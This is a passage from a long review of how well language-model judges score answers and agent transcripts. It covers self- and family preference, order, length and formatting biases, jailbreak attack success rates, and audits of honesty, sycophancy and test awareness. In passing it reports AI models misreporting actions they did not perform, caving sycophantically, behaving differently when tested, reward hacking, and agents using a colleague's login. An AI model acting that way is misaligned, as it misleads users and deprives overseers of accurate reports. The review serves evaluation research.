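One proposed cause is that judges favour text they find easy to predict. A model tends to assign high probabilities to its own writing and to that of models in the same family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation with four families of open models. No model judged its own output, so any favouritism had to be towards other models in the judge's family.

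The study measures family bias by comparing a judge's votes for its own family's answers with other judges' votes for the same answers. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% of the vote, while the other three judges gave them only 42.1%, a bias of 7.6 percentage points. The Yi judge's votes alone would not reveal this bias, because it gave Yi's weak answers about the same share as it gave other models' answers. The bias was positive in all four families, from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Adding human verdicts on quality to the analysis hardly changed the result.

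The judges also predicted text from their own model family more easily, giving each token an average probability of about 0.50, compared with 0.25 for other text. Adding this difference to the statistical model shrank the family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues do not treat this as proof of causation. Related models also share opinions, formats and ways of ordering an answer, all of which can make text more predictable, and the study measured predictability only on the first 400 characters.

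Familiarity doesn't fully explain self-preference. Pombal and colleagues compared judges' own outputs with other models' outputs that were about equally predictable. Among the most predictable quarter of outputs, self-preference disappeared on IFEval and nearly disappeared on HealthBench, but the self-preference ratio on code was still 1.48.

Another proposed cause is that models recognise their own writing. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open models whether they had written each output. On code, the ratio was 1.88 when a judge correctly identified its own output and 0.72 when it did not. The difference on IFEval was much smaller (1.16 and 1.09). Causation could also run the other way, since a model that considers a piece of code correct may be more inclined to say it wrote that code.

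Judges can favour their own answers without being told who wrote them, and in the medical study, naming the author didn't increase the bias. When Ansari and colleagues showed the judges which model had written each answer, the average rank bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions. This seems to conflict with Chae and colleagues' finding that the label "your own selection" raises scores. However, a judge may not connect a model name with itself, whereas that label tells it directly that the selection is its own.

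Family bias also appears in other tasks. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), all four judges favoured their own family's replies to customer complaints. GPT-5 did so least, although it had the highest ratio on code. A judge's bias on one task therefore does not reliably predict its bias on another. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that, in most pairs of a judge and a related model, the judge favoured that model more than human labellers and six other judges did.

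Models from different companies can be related too, because developers often train one model on text written by another. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed in *Preference Leakage* that a judge may favour a model trained on text the judge wrote. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of each of two smaller models on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the copies against one another.

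The preference leakage score compares two judges on the same pair of trained models. Suppose the model trained on GPT-4o's answers wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's 60% is 20% higher than that. If Gemini favours the model trained on its own answers by the same proportion, the score is 20%.

| Judges compared | Mistral 7B copies | Qwen 2.5 14B copies |
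|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The large scores all involve Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 may have had similar preferences, in which case each would favour the other's trained copy about as much as its own, and the score would be near zero. The bias grew with the share of training text that came from the related model. Users usually can't check for this, because most developers don't disclose their training data.

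### Panels and other remedies

Changing the prompt has helped only in some cases. Yang and colleagues had four of the most biased models choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority of the five choices. This reduced their bias by 31.5% on average, but more than half of the improvement came from one model, LongCat. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning first sometimes raised the bias slightly. Roytburg and colleagues also found that reasoning had inconsistent effects. In the medical study, removing the rubric left the bias almost unchanged (1.26 positions).

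The most common remedy is a panel of judges from several families. In a majority vote of five, one biased vote matters only when the other four are evenly split. On the programming problems, such a panel reduced the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20 to 4.2 and the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.8 to 1.3. On IFEval, the reductions were too small to be significant. Self-preference probably doesn't explain all of the remaining 4.2, because four of the five votes came from unrelated models. GPT-5's few failures seem hard for any judge to spot.

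A large panel can still get a close ranking wrong if models rank their own answers. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Sol had an average rank of 4.30 across all eight judges, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 at 4.39 (lower is better). Without each model's ranking of its own answers, the averages are 4.67 for Sol and 4.47 for Sonnet, which puts Sonnet ahead. Sol's average still includes a ranking by Terra, a related model.

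The choice of panel members matters for the same reason. Awuni and colleagues found that changing which model families were on the panel altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a balanced panel. *CoEval* (2026) reports that the mix of families matters more than the number of judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that extra votes from the same model hardly improved accuracy.

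Accurate panel members are not necessarily impartial. Pombal and colleagues credit the benefit of panels mainly to high-quality judges, but their analysis predicts each member's individual ratio, which rises with accuracy. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of code and also had the highest ratio.

A developer comparing models can exclude each judge's verdicts on answers from its own family and average the rest. This removes the most direct form of self-preference, but it gives each model a slightly different set of judges, which can be unfair if some are stricter than others. It also doesn't remove a bias that passes from one company's model to another's through training data, or make the remaining judges independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges from seven families shared so many mistakes that they were worth only about two independent ones.

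## Order, length and style: features that sway a judge without changing the content

Judges from many model families react to features that have little to do with an answer's content, and a panel can't cancel a bias that all its members share. A judge may prefer an answer because it comes first, is longer or has more headings. Researchers test for this by changing one feature, keeping the content the same, and counting how often the verdict changes.

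### Swapping the two answers

A tester can check a pairwise judge without human labels by showing it the same two answers in both orders. If the judge picks whichever answer comes first both times, it has chosen two different winners, so at least one verdict is wrong.

Chen and colleagues ran it on the two parts of LongJudgeBench that compare pairs of texts. The table shows how often each judge contradicted itself by choosing the same position in both orders. The last column, calculated from the published accuracies, covers only the pairs on which the judge was consistent.

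| Judge | Contradictory, creative writing | Contradictory, medical reviews | Right when consistent, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% | 23.3% | 57% |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 16.0% | 21.1% | 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 33.3% | 61% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 21.3% | 37.8% | 68% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% | 38.9% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 55.6% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 45.6% | 72% |
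| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 48.9% | 55% |

Kimi-K2.6 rarely contradicted itself on creative writing, but it was right on only 57% of the pairs it judged consistently. DeepSeek-V4-Flash contradicted itself on most pairs and was right on 72% of the rest.

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, four judges compared pairs of short newspaper summaries and had to pick a winner. They gave contradictory verdicts on 24% to 53% of pairs when the order was swapped. The two summaries in these pairs were hardly more similar in wording or meaning than those in other pairs, so a developer can't easily predict which pairs need a second look. The contradiction rates are high, but they come from short texts, so they don't show that long texts make order bias worse.

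Judges differ in which position they favour. When the 12 judges in *PRIMEAPE* saw each pair of answers in both orders, they chose whichever answer came first in 15.0% of cases and whichever came second in 4.2%, but GPT-5 leaned slightly towards the second. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), most of the eight judges leaned towards the second version, and only GPT-5.4 showed no clear order effect on overall preference.

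The layout of the prompt may explain some of this variation. In the newspaper study, judges tended to favour the summary next to the article. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first-placed summary in both orders 52 times as often as the second-placed one. When the article came last, the model favoured the second-placed summary by a factor of 3.6.

### What averaging both orders repairs

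Chen and colleagues judge each pair of answers in both orders and average the results. Suppose a judge compares systems X and Y on 100 questions. On 40 of them it picks whichever answer comes first. On the other 60 it judges by content and prefers X 24 times. X then wins 64% of comparisons if its answers always come first and 24% if they always come second.

The average is 44%, which correctly puts Y ahead. However, X won only 40% of the questions that the judge decided on content, so including the other questions shrinks Y's lead from 20 points to 12. Averaging also doesn't correct verdicts that are wrong in both orders.

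Some developers count a pair as a tie when the judge's verdict changes after the two answers are swapped. Soumik (2026) tested this rule on MT-Bench and LLMBar in *Judging the Judges*, which shares its title with the 2024 paper on kappa. The table shows how often the judges agreed with the reference labels.

| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, both orders | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, both orders |
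|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |

Recording a tie when the judge's verdict changed with the order of the answers helped a little on MT-Bench and hurt on LLMBar. People called some MT-Bench pairs ties, so a tie can be the right verdict there. In LLMBar, one answer is always better, so every tie counts as an error. A judge that saw the same pair in only one order would have some chance of being right.

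A judge can also have good evidence for a verdict it reaches in only one order. In *Tampered ML* (2026), judges compared an original piece of machine learning research with a version that contained a planted flaw. When a judge preferred the original in only one order, another model checked whether its explanation identified the flaw. The more capable judges had identified it in over 86% of these cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 92%. Scoring such a pair as a tie discards a correct finding, which a third model call comparing the two explanations might recover.

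Better prompts reduce order disagreements. In the newspaper study, letting judges answer "equal" and having them assess the summaries criterion by criterion before the verdict cut these disagreements by 44% to 65% across the judges and layouts tested. Part of this reduction comes from judges declining to choose, because the measure counts "equal" in both orders as agreement. In Soumik's study, a prompt that asked for criterion scores and step-by-step reasoning lowered Claude Sonnet 4's share of ties under the swap rule from 32.8% to 12.5%.

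### Telling order from chance

A judge's verdict can also change by chance, because models usually pick each token at random from the likely ones. If a judge prefers answer X with probability *p* in either order, its verdicts in the two orders differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 50%.

Awuni and colleagues used this limit to show that chance alone can't explain their judges' reversal rates, which reached 55.4% overall and 78.8% for Gemma 2. Chance alone also can't explain GPT-4o-mini's 78.7% rate on creative writing.

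When the contradiction rate is below 50%, the direction of the contradictions is more informative. If they arise only by chance, a judge is equally likely to choose the first answer in both orders or the second answer in both orders. Each outcome has probability *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the judge chooses a given answer regardless of order. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second of two summaries in both orders 794 times and the first only once. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second summary in *BayesJudge*, although it had favoured the first answer in *PRIMEAPE*.

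In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) repeated the same comparisons to measure how much a judge's verdicts vary by chance. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared two good answers to each of 29 questions 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the trials went against the judge's own majority verdict. This flip rate averaged 2.9% on about half of the questions and 23.6% on the rest.

Two single runs disagree with each other at a higher rate than the flip rate. On a question with a flip rate of 20%, they differ 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time.

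The 13.6% probably includes some order effects, because Yagubyan describes shuffling the order of the answers between trials. Shuffling also makes another result hard to interpret. GPT-4o-mini preferred "answer A" on 21 of the 29 questions, which Yagubyan reads as a bias towards the first position. But if the order was random, "answer A" referred to the same answer wherever it appeared. GPT-4o-mini had written all the A answers, so the result could be self-preference, as Yagubyan acknowledges.

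In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), answer order affected the verdicts of Jev, a model that returns choices and probabilities instead of written text, much more than chance did. Repeating 493 identical requests gave the same winner 98.6% of the time, while swapping the order changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs.

Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, reduces chance variation but doesn't remove it. At a temperature of zero, the flip rates Yagubyan measured fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. When Rao and Callison-Burch had a newer judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, repeat 82 verdicts on single criteria, 11 of them changed.

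Another remedy is to repeat the judgment and take the majority verdict. In Yagubyan's data, one trial matched the 50-trial majority 86.6% of the time, a vote of three matched it about 90% of the time, and a vote of 11 about 95%. On the less stable questions, reaching 90% agreement took 15 trials. Voting only recovers the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong. If the answers appear in the same order in every trial, the order bias also remains.

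Scoring each answer alone avoids order effects between answers, but the scores still vary by chance. In Yagubyan's study, a single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points on a ten-point scale. The two answers' mean scores differed by an average of 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, which is too little for one score per answer to separate them.

### When a preference for longer answers is a bias

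In the newspaper study, the longer summary won 74% of the pairs that had a clear winner. This alone doesn't show a bias, because a longer summary can cover more of the article, and people often prefer longer answers too.

The researchers then set a target of a tenth of the article's length. A program counted the words in each summary and sent it back to the model until it was within 10% of the target. The average difference in length shrank to about one word, and the longer summary won only 57% of the time. The fall from 74% suggests that length mattered, but rewriting a summary also changes what it says, so the fall doesn't measure the effect of length alone.

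Comparing judges with people on the same pairs can isolate the length bias. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time and human annotators 60.2%. Ten of the 12 judges chose it more often than people did. For overall quality, judges and people chose the longer answer almost equally often when the two answers were within 25% of each other in length, but judges chose it 9.1 percentage points more often than people when it was at least twice as long.

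This comparison shows how much more judges favour longer answers than people do. If the human annotators also overvalued length, the comparison understates the judges' bias. The longer answers also differed in content, so judges may have been rewarding something other than length. The result varied by language, and in Hindi judges chose the longer answer slightly less often than people did.

Padding answers gives a more controlled test of length bias. Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash expand 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding facts. A fair judge should call each pair a tie, or perhaps prefer the original. The first column of the table below shows the share of verdicts for the padded answer minus the share for the original, so zero means no preference. The second column gives the same measure for a test comparing answers in Markdown (a simple notation for headings, bold text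 and lists) with the same content in plain prose.

| Judge | Padded over original | Markdown over plain prose |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Three judges favoured the padded answer, GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude leaned towards the shorter one. Claude's result is weak evidence that it prefers shorter answers, because a score of −0.12 over 50 pairs means only six more verdicts for the original than for the padded version. But it shows that a correction that assumes every judge favours length would be wrong for some judges.

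Soumik also tested whether judges recognise an answer that is longer for a good reason. The test paired each of 25 complete answers with a copy cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so none of them simply preferred short text, though an answer that stops less than halfway through is easy to spot.

No method in Soumik's study reduced length bias in all the judges. Developers can also correct for length after the judging. AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model, began doing this in 2024 with a method by Dubois and colleagues called length-controlled win rates. The method fits a regression to the judge's verdicts. If *w* is the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer, a simplified version is

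ln(*w* / (1 − *w*)) = model strength + β × length difference + question effect,

where β measures how strongly the verdicts follow length. The program then sets the length difference to zero and recalculates the win rate. Say a model's strength is 0.2, β is 0.8, the scaled length difference is 0.5 and the question effect is zero. The right-hand side is 0.6, which corresponds to a win rate of 65%. Without the length term it is 0.2, or 55%.

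The corrected figure estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. The correction removes every advantage that goes along with length, including real ones such as covering more of what users asked for. The risk of removing credit the model earned is greater for research reports, where coverage is part of the task, than for the short answers in AlpacaEval.

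### Formatting, tone and authority

Formatting had the largest effect in Soumik's study for every judge except Llama, which favoured padding about as much. To check whether Markdown simply makes answers easier to read, Soumik asked two people to compare 30 of the pairs. They preferred the Markdown version 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges between 73% and 97%. Two people and 30 pairs are too few to establish the size of the bias, but the gap between some judges and the two people is very large.

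Soumik concludes that formatting matters far more than order, which scored at most 0.04 on the same scale. But the order test used two identical answers and allowed ties. A judge that detects that the answers are identical will call a tie and show no bias, even if order would sway its choice between two different answers of similar quality. The conclusion therefore doesn't apply to comparisons like those in LongJudgeBench.

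Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference for Markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. Combining that reasoning with criterion scores and judging the answers in both orders gave the largest gains in agreement with people on MT-Bench, from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the combined method slightly raised Claude's preference for Markdown, from 0.68 to 0.73, so a judge can agree with people more often without being any less swayed by formatting.

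The most reliable remedy is probably to convert all answers to the same format before judging, as Soumik recommends. This takes little effort and doesn't depend on the judge following an instruction to ignore formatting.

*Auditing the Judge*, a November 2026 preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University, looks for biases without starting from a list of known ones. It collects cases where judges disagree with people and searches them for features the judges seem to reward. It then takes cases where judges and people agree, rewrites the answers to change one feature at a time, and measures how the judges' decisions shift.

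According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026), rewriting answers as comprehensive lists reversed 28.6% of verdicts on average. Rewrites that focused on implementation reversed 19.6%, those with a professional tone 15.4%, those with technical jargon 8.3% and those with a narrative structure 7.9%. GPT-4o changed its verdict in 39.4% of the list rewrites and, in a separate test, in 36.6% of cases where only the length changed.

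Some of these reversals may have causes other than bias. A rewrite that focuses on implementation may add practical steps that a reader wants, and a comprehensive list may cover more points. Some verdicts would also have changed by chance if the judge had reassessed the original answers. The figures for jargon and narrative structure are lower than Yagubyan's average flip rate of 13.6%, although the two studies used different judges and answers.

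The preprint also proposes a regression that estimates how much each feature moves a judge's decision and subtracts that amount, without retraining the judge. EconoTimes reports that this method corrected about 31.8% of the shifts caused by bias.

Recent figures on deference to authority are scarcer. The usual test, as in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), adds invented citations and institution names to a wrong answer but not to the correct one. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) covered authority and 11 other biases, and found that most judges, including strong ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were susceptible to several of the 12.

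Authority can also come from outside the answer. In one example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), an agent moved 200 rows of data from one database to another. The judge inspected the result, confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, and scored the work 0.99. When the prompt included an "expert" assessment that wrongly criticised the transfer, the judge confirmed the same 200 rows but lowered the score to 0.70 and failed the work. This is a single case, but it shows that a judge can check the facts correctly and still defer to a false opinion. The paper also cites earlier findings that judges penalise expressions of uncertainty.

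### Which of these features long answers contain more of

A research report usually has more headings, lists, technical terms and citations than a one-paragraph answer, so it has more of the features that swayed judges in these tests. In pairwise judging, these features matter only if one answer has more of them than the other, but long answers can differ greatly, as the surveys in LongJudgeBench do. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges favoured length more than people did, mainly when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. In pointwise judging, no competing answer offsets these features, which may help explain Qwen3-Max's high score for the chemistry report.

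Order differs from length and style because a long answer doesn't contain more of it. But judging two reports in both orders takes more compute as they get longer, since the judge has to process each report twice.

People are sometimes more impressed by appearance than model judges are. In *DSArena* (2026), people and model judges compared the work of data science agents, including their reports. People gave more weight than the judges to visual clarity and presentation, and less to statistical justification. They also chose the wordier work slightly more often. But the judges favored signs of effort more strongly, choosing the agent with more tool calls 67.9% of the time, compared with 60.6% for people.

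Removing formatting is also less clearly right for a report than for a short answer, because headings and tables help a reader find things in a long document. A developer could have the judge check the facts and coverage in a plain-text copy and assess the structure in the original. To test the effect of length, the developer could pad some reports with material that adds nothing and see whether their scores rise. Soumik's padding test used only expanded versions of ordinary answers, so its results may not hold for long reports.

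## Can model judges score harmfulness, honesty and sycophancy?

A judge can check a report's factual claims from a plain-text copy because a claim is true or false whoever makes it. Safety researchers also use model judges to score properties that depend on more than the text. Suppose a user writes, "I feel fine, so I've decided to stop taking my blood pressure tablets. That's sensible, isn't it?" A chatbot replies that stopping is reasonable for anyone who feels well.

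Judging whether this reply is harmful requires knowing that high blood pressure is dangerous and often causes no symptoms. Judging whether it is dishonest also requires knowing whether the chatbot believes it. Sycophancy means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy, so detecting it requires knowing what the chatbot would have told a user who planned to keep taking the tablets. The conversation contains most of the evidence needed to judge harmfulness, but not honesty or sycophancy.

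### Harmfulness

Developers often use harmfulness judges to test a model's safeguards. They send the model requests it should refuse, often altered by an automated attack, and a judge flags the harmful replies. The share of requests that produce a flagged reply is called the attack success rate.

Some specialised judges do well on standard examples. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four such judges on 100 replies, half of them harmful according to a majority of the human annotators. WildGuard classified 93% correctly, Llama Guard 3 92%, the judge from the HarmBench benchmark 83% and ShieldGemma 70%.

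Eiras and colleagues then had another model rewrite the replies in three styles without changing their meaning. New human labels matched the old ones at least 99% of the time, but the judges were less consistent. In one style, the HarmBench judge missed 36% of the harmful replies, up from 12%, and WildGuard missed 12%, up from 2%. The samples are small, so the HarmBench judge's increase represents only 12 replies. Another style made all four judges slightly more accurate. When the researchers deliberately manipulated the replies, WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the original set, missed every harmful one.

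Attacks can also change what replies look like. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four open models on 100 harmful requests, submitted in five ways that ranged from plain prompting to automated attacks. Human annotators labelled 6,642 replies. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four specialised judges were right only slightly more than half the time on average. One of them, JailJudge, had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.64 on Llama 3.1 8B's replies, so a different threshold would not have helped much.

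These figures probably make the judges look worse than they would on all replies. Most attack attempts fail, so labelling every reply would have cost too much. The researchers first ran StrongREJECT, a judge that Souly and colleagues introduced in 2024, and had people label only the replies it flagged. This removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and left real successes mixed with StrongREJECT's false alarms, which may also be hard for other judges. The study also can't show how many harmful replies StrongREJECT missed. The four judges tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

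The finding still matters for attack success rates, because those rates count flagged replies. Of the 6,642 replies StrongREJECT flagged in this sample, people rated only 1,437 (22%) as harmful, so most of the flags were false alarms. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.)

False alarms add up when an attack makes many attempts. The Best-of-N attack can try up to 10,000 variations of one request, and evaluators usually count it as a success if the judge flags any of the replies. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies and its mistakes are independent, the probability that it flags at least one of 1,000 harmless replies is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. In one of the study's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks before a correction for false alarms and the lowest after it. Collecting several flagged replies for each request,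 instead of stopping at the first, made the results more reliable.

A panel of judges did not solve the problem. On some requests, the judges were nearly unanimous and still wrong. One judge was right on only 17% of the replies that the other three all misjudged. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that the judges that agreed most with people were not always the least affected by irrelevant surface features, and that larger models were not always better. Choosing panel members that were less affected by these features helped only partly.

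Judges and annotators may also disagree because they define harm differently. The annotators in *A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled willingness to comply, so they could count instructions as harmful even if the instructions would not work. A developer worried about real damage might count only replies that would help someone cause it. A judge built for one definition will look inaccurate when tested on labels that follow the other.

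Stating the definition in the prompt may not be enough. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found that they could learn from new information but were unlikely to change their verdicts when the context or the stated definition of safety conflicted with their own idea of safety. For example, a poison control centre may want its chatbot to tell staff which dose of a medicine is lethal, but a judge might flag that answer even if the prompt allowed it. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, found that judges also tend to be more lenient about a rule when it is part of a larger set.

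### Honesty

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false. The chatbot's reply in the example is a mistake if the chatbot believes that people who feel well can safely stop their tablets, but it looks dishonest if the chatbot gives the correct advice when asked neutrally. A judge that knows only the medical facts can't tell these cases apart. It would also miss the dishonesty of a chatbot that says something true while believing it is false.

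*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that many honesty tests measure accuracy instead. MASK separates the two by finding out what the model believes and then giving it a reason to say something else. A model might say, when asked directly, that a company has recalled one of its products. If it is then told to act as the company's spokesperson, it might tell a customer that there has never been a recall. The second statement contradicts the first, which is evidence of a lie. Comparing the first statement with the known facts measures accuracy.

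MASK measures honesty separately from accuracy. This makes judging easier, because the judge only has to decide whether two statements conflict. Larger models were more accurate on MASK but no more honest, so a test that treated accuracy as honesty would have wrongly shown them to be more honest.

The model's belief is uncertain because the model may answer differently when the question is worded differently, or give a false answer even to a neutral question. People can't observe the belief either, so their labels can only show whether the judge compared the two statements correctly.

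*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes MASK as having more than 1,500 examples in six categories. In one category, the prompt gives the model the facts and encourages it to tell the user something different. The judge can then compare the model's statement with the prompt, without asking what the model believes.

An agent's record of its work can serve the same purpose. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated tasks in which Claude Opus 4.8 reported actions it had not performed. A judge with the full record can check such a report against the actions, but Mohammadi's simulated support desk showed that a judge can't do this from the final message alone.

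A judge can't always tell from the record whether an agent's claim is true. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) examined an automatic detector that decides whether an agent verified its work, which a judge would need to know to assess a claim such as "I checked the result." Human reviewers found no verification in 75 of 81 records, so a detector that always answered "no" would have agreed with them 93% of the time. The real detector's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.29, even though the reviewers could see its labels, which makes agreement more likely.

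Two other annotators labelled 40 randomly chosen records without seeing any labels, and their kappa with each other was also 0.29. The detector may be poor, but the low agreement between people suggests that the question is unclear. For example, an agent that opens a file after editing it could be checking the edit or looking for the next thing to change.

A judge faces the same difficulty when deciding whether a model knows it is being tested. This matters because the model may behave better in a test than in real use. Ahlqvist and colleagues had judges look for statements of suspicion, which gives only a lower bound because a model can suspect a test without saying so. They also showed the tested model two transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. They consider this closer to an upper bound, since a model that can spot a test when asked may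 not notice one by itself.

### Sycophancy

Agreeing with a user is sycophantic only if the user is wrong. When questions have known answers, a tester can measure sycophancy without judging individual replies by asking each question twice, once neutrally and once with the user suggesting a wrong answer. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right when asked neutrally but only 60 when the user suggests a wrong answer, the suggestions reduced its correct answers by 20.

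If all 40 wrong answers in the second test agree with the user, a judge that sees only those conversations may call them all sycophantic. But the model got 20 questions wrong without the suggestion. Comparing the two tests shows how often the suggestion changed the outcome, and the judge only has to recognise whether each answer is correct.

Praise is harder to score because there is no single correct amount for a given essay or business plan. Anthropic's description of Petri, a tool that tests models in simulated conversations, includes excessive praise in its definition of sycophancy. A tester could vary who supposedly wrote the essay and see whether the praise changes, but judging whether the praise in one conversation is excessive requires an opinion of the essay.

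A change of position within a conversation is some evidence of sycophancy. In the audits by Ahlqvist and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 sometimes gave in after a single objection from a sympathetic user. The judge still has to decide whether the objection justified the change, because holding firm would be worse if the user had corrected a factual error.

*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports how well three judges agreed on Petri transcripts. The table covers sycophancy, compliance with harmful requests, and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task properly). Alpha is Krippendorff's alpha for all three judges, and the other columns give rank correlations between pairs of judges.

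| Behaviour | Transcripts | Alpha | GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K3 and MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 160 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Reward hacking | 240 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Sycophancy | 240 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The judges agreed most about sycophancy. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 ranked the transcripts very similarly for all three behaviours, while MiniMax M2.5 differed from both. However, the judges could agree and still be wrong, for example if all three mistake ordinary warmth for sycophancy.

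Fewer studies compare model judges with human labels for sycophancy than for harmfulness. The study of replies to users with signs of psychosis is relevant because agreeing with a delusion can be sycophantic, but its labels measured clinical safety rather than sycophancy.

### Checking the judges in behaviour audits

Developers now score many of these properties together in automated behaviour audits. In Petri, an auditor model receives a short scenario description. It plays the user and invents the results of the tested model's actions, such as the contents of a file the tested model opens. A judge model then scores the transcript for several properties, and people review the most concerning cases. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

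People can check only a small part of what model judges score. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors each ran 181 scenarios on every tested model, and three judges scored each of the 362 resulting transcripts, giving 1,086 sets of scores per model. The announcement compares models by their average scores but gives no figure for the judges' agreement with human labels.

Bloom, another tool from Anthropic, measures one chosen behaviour across many scenarios. To validate its judge, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) labelled 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours by hand and had 11 models score them. The rank correlation with the human scores was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had refined the judging prompt by studying these two models' mistakes, which may have given the models an advantage.

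With 40 transcripts, a correlation of 0.86 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.75 to 0.92. There are only about three transcripts per behaviour on average, too few to show whether the judge detects some behaviours well and others poorly. The correlation also pools different kinds of conversation, so it doesn't show whether agreement falls as transcripts get longer.

Like AUROC, a rank correlation doesn't measure how strict the judge is. Strictness matters because Bloom reports the share of transcripts that score at least 7 out of 10. Suppose ten transcripts deserve scores of 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The correct share is 30%, but a judge that adds one point to every score would report 60% while keeping the transcripts in the same order.

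Gupta and colleagues partly addressed this by sorting the scores into low, medium and high. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently in the low and high groups. The few large disagreements followed no clear pattern, and some involved very technical transcripts or borderline behaviour. In another test, GPT-5's scores varied much more than the Claude models' when a judge scored the same transcript five times.

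The researchers also tested Bloom without human scores. They gave a Claude model hidden instructions to show one of ten quirks, such as promoting itself, and compared it with the same model without the instructions. Bloom told the two apart for every quirk except self-promotion. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one. The test shows that Bloom can detect quirks that a model has been told to show, but milder, uninstructed behaviour may be harder.

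Ahlqvist and colleagues, including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, compared ways of setting up Petri's judge. They annotated 65 transcripts by hand for signs that the model knew it was in a test. A judge that scored one property per call matched the human labels better than Petri's default judge, which scores every property in one call. This fits the evidence that scoring several criteria together can change the individual verdicts. But all 65 transcripts had already been flagged for signs of test awareness, so the comparison can't measure how many cases a judge misses.

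*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) tests whether coding agents exceed their instructions, for example by using a colleague's login after their own fails. Many audits use a broad score, but this one also uses narrow judges that look for one specific action. The action is visible in the record, so the judge has little to infer. The judge can also mark a verdict as a close call.

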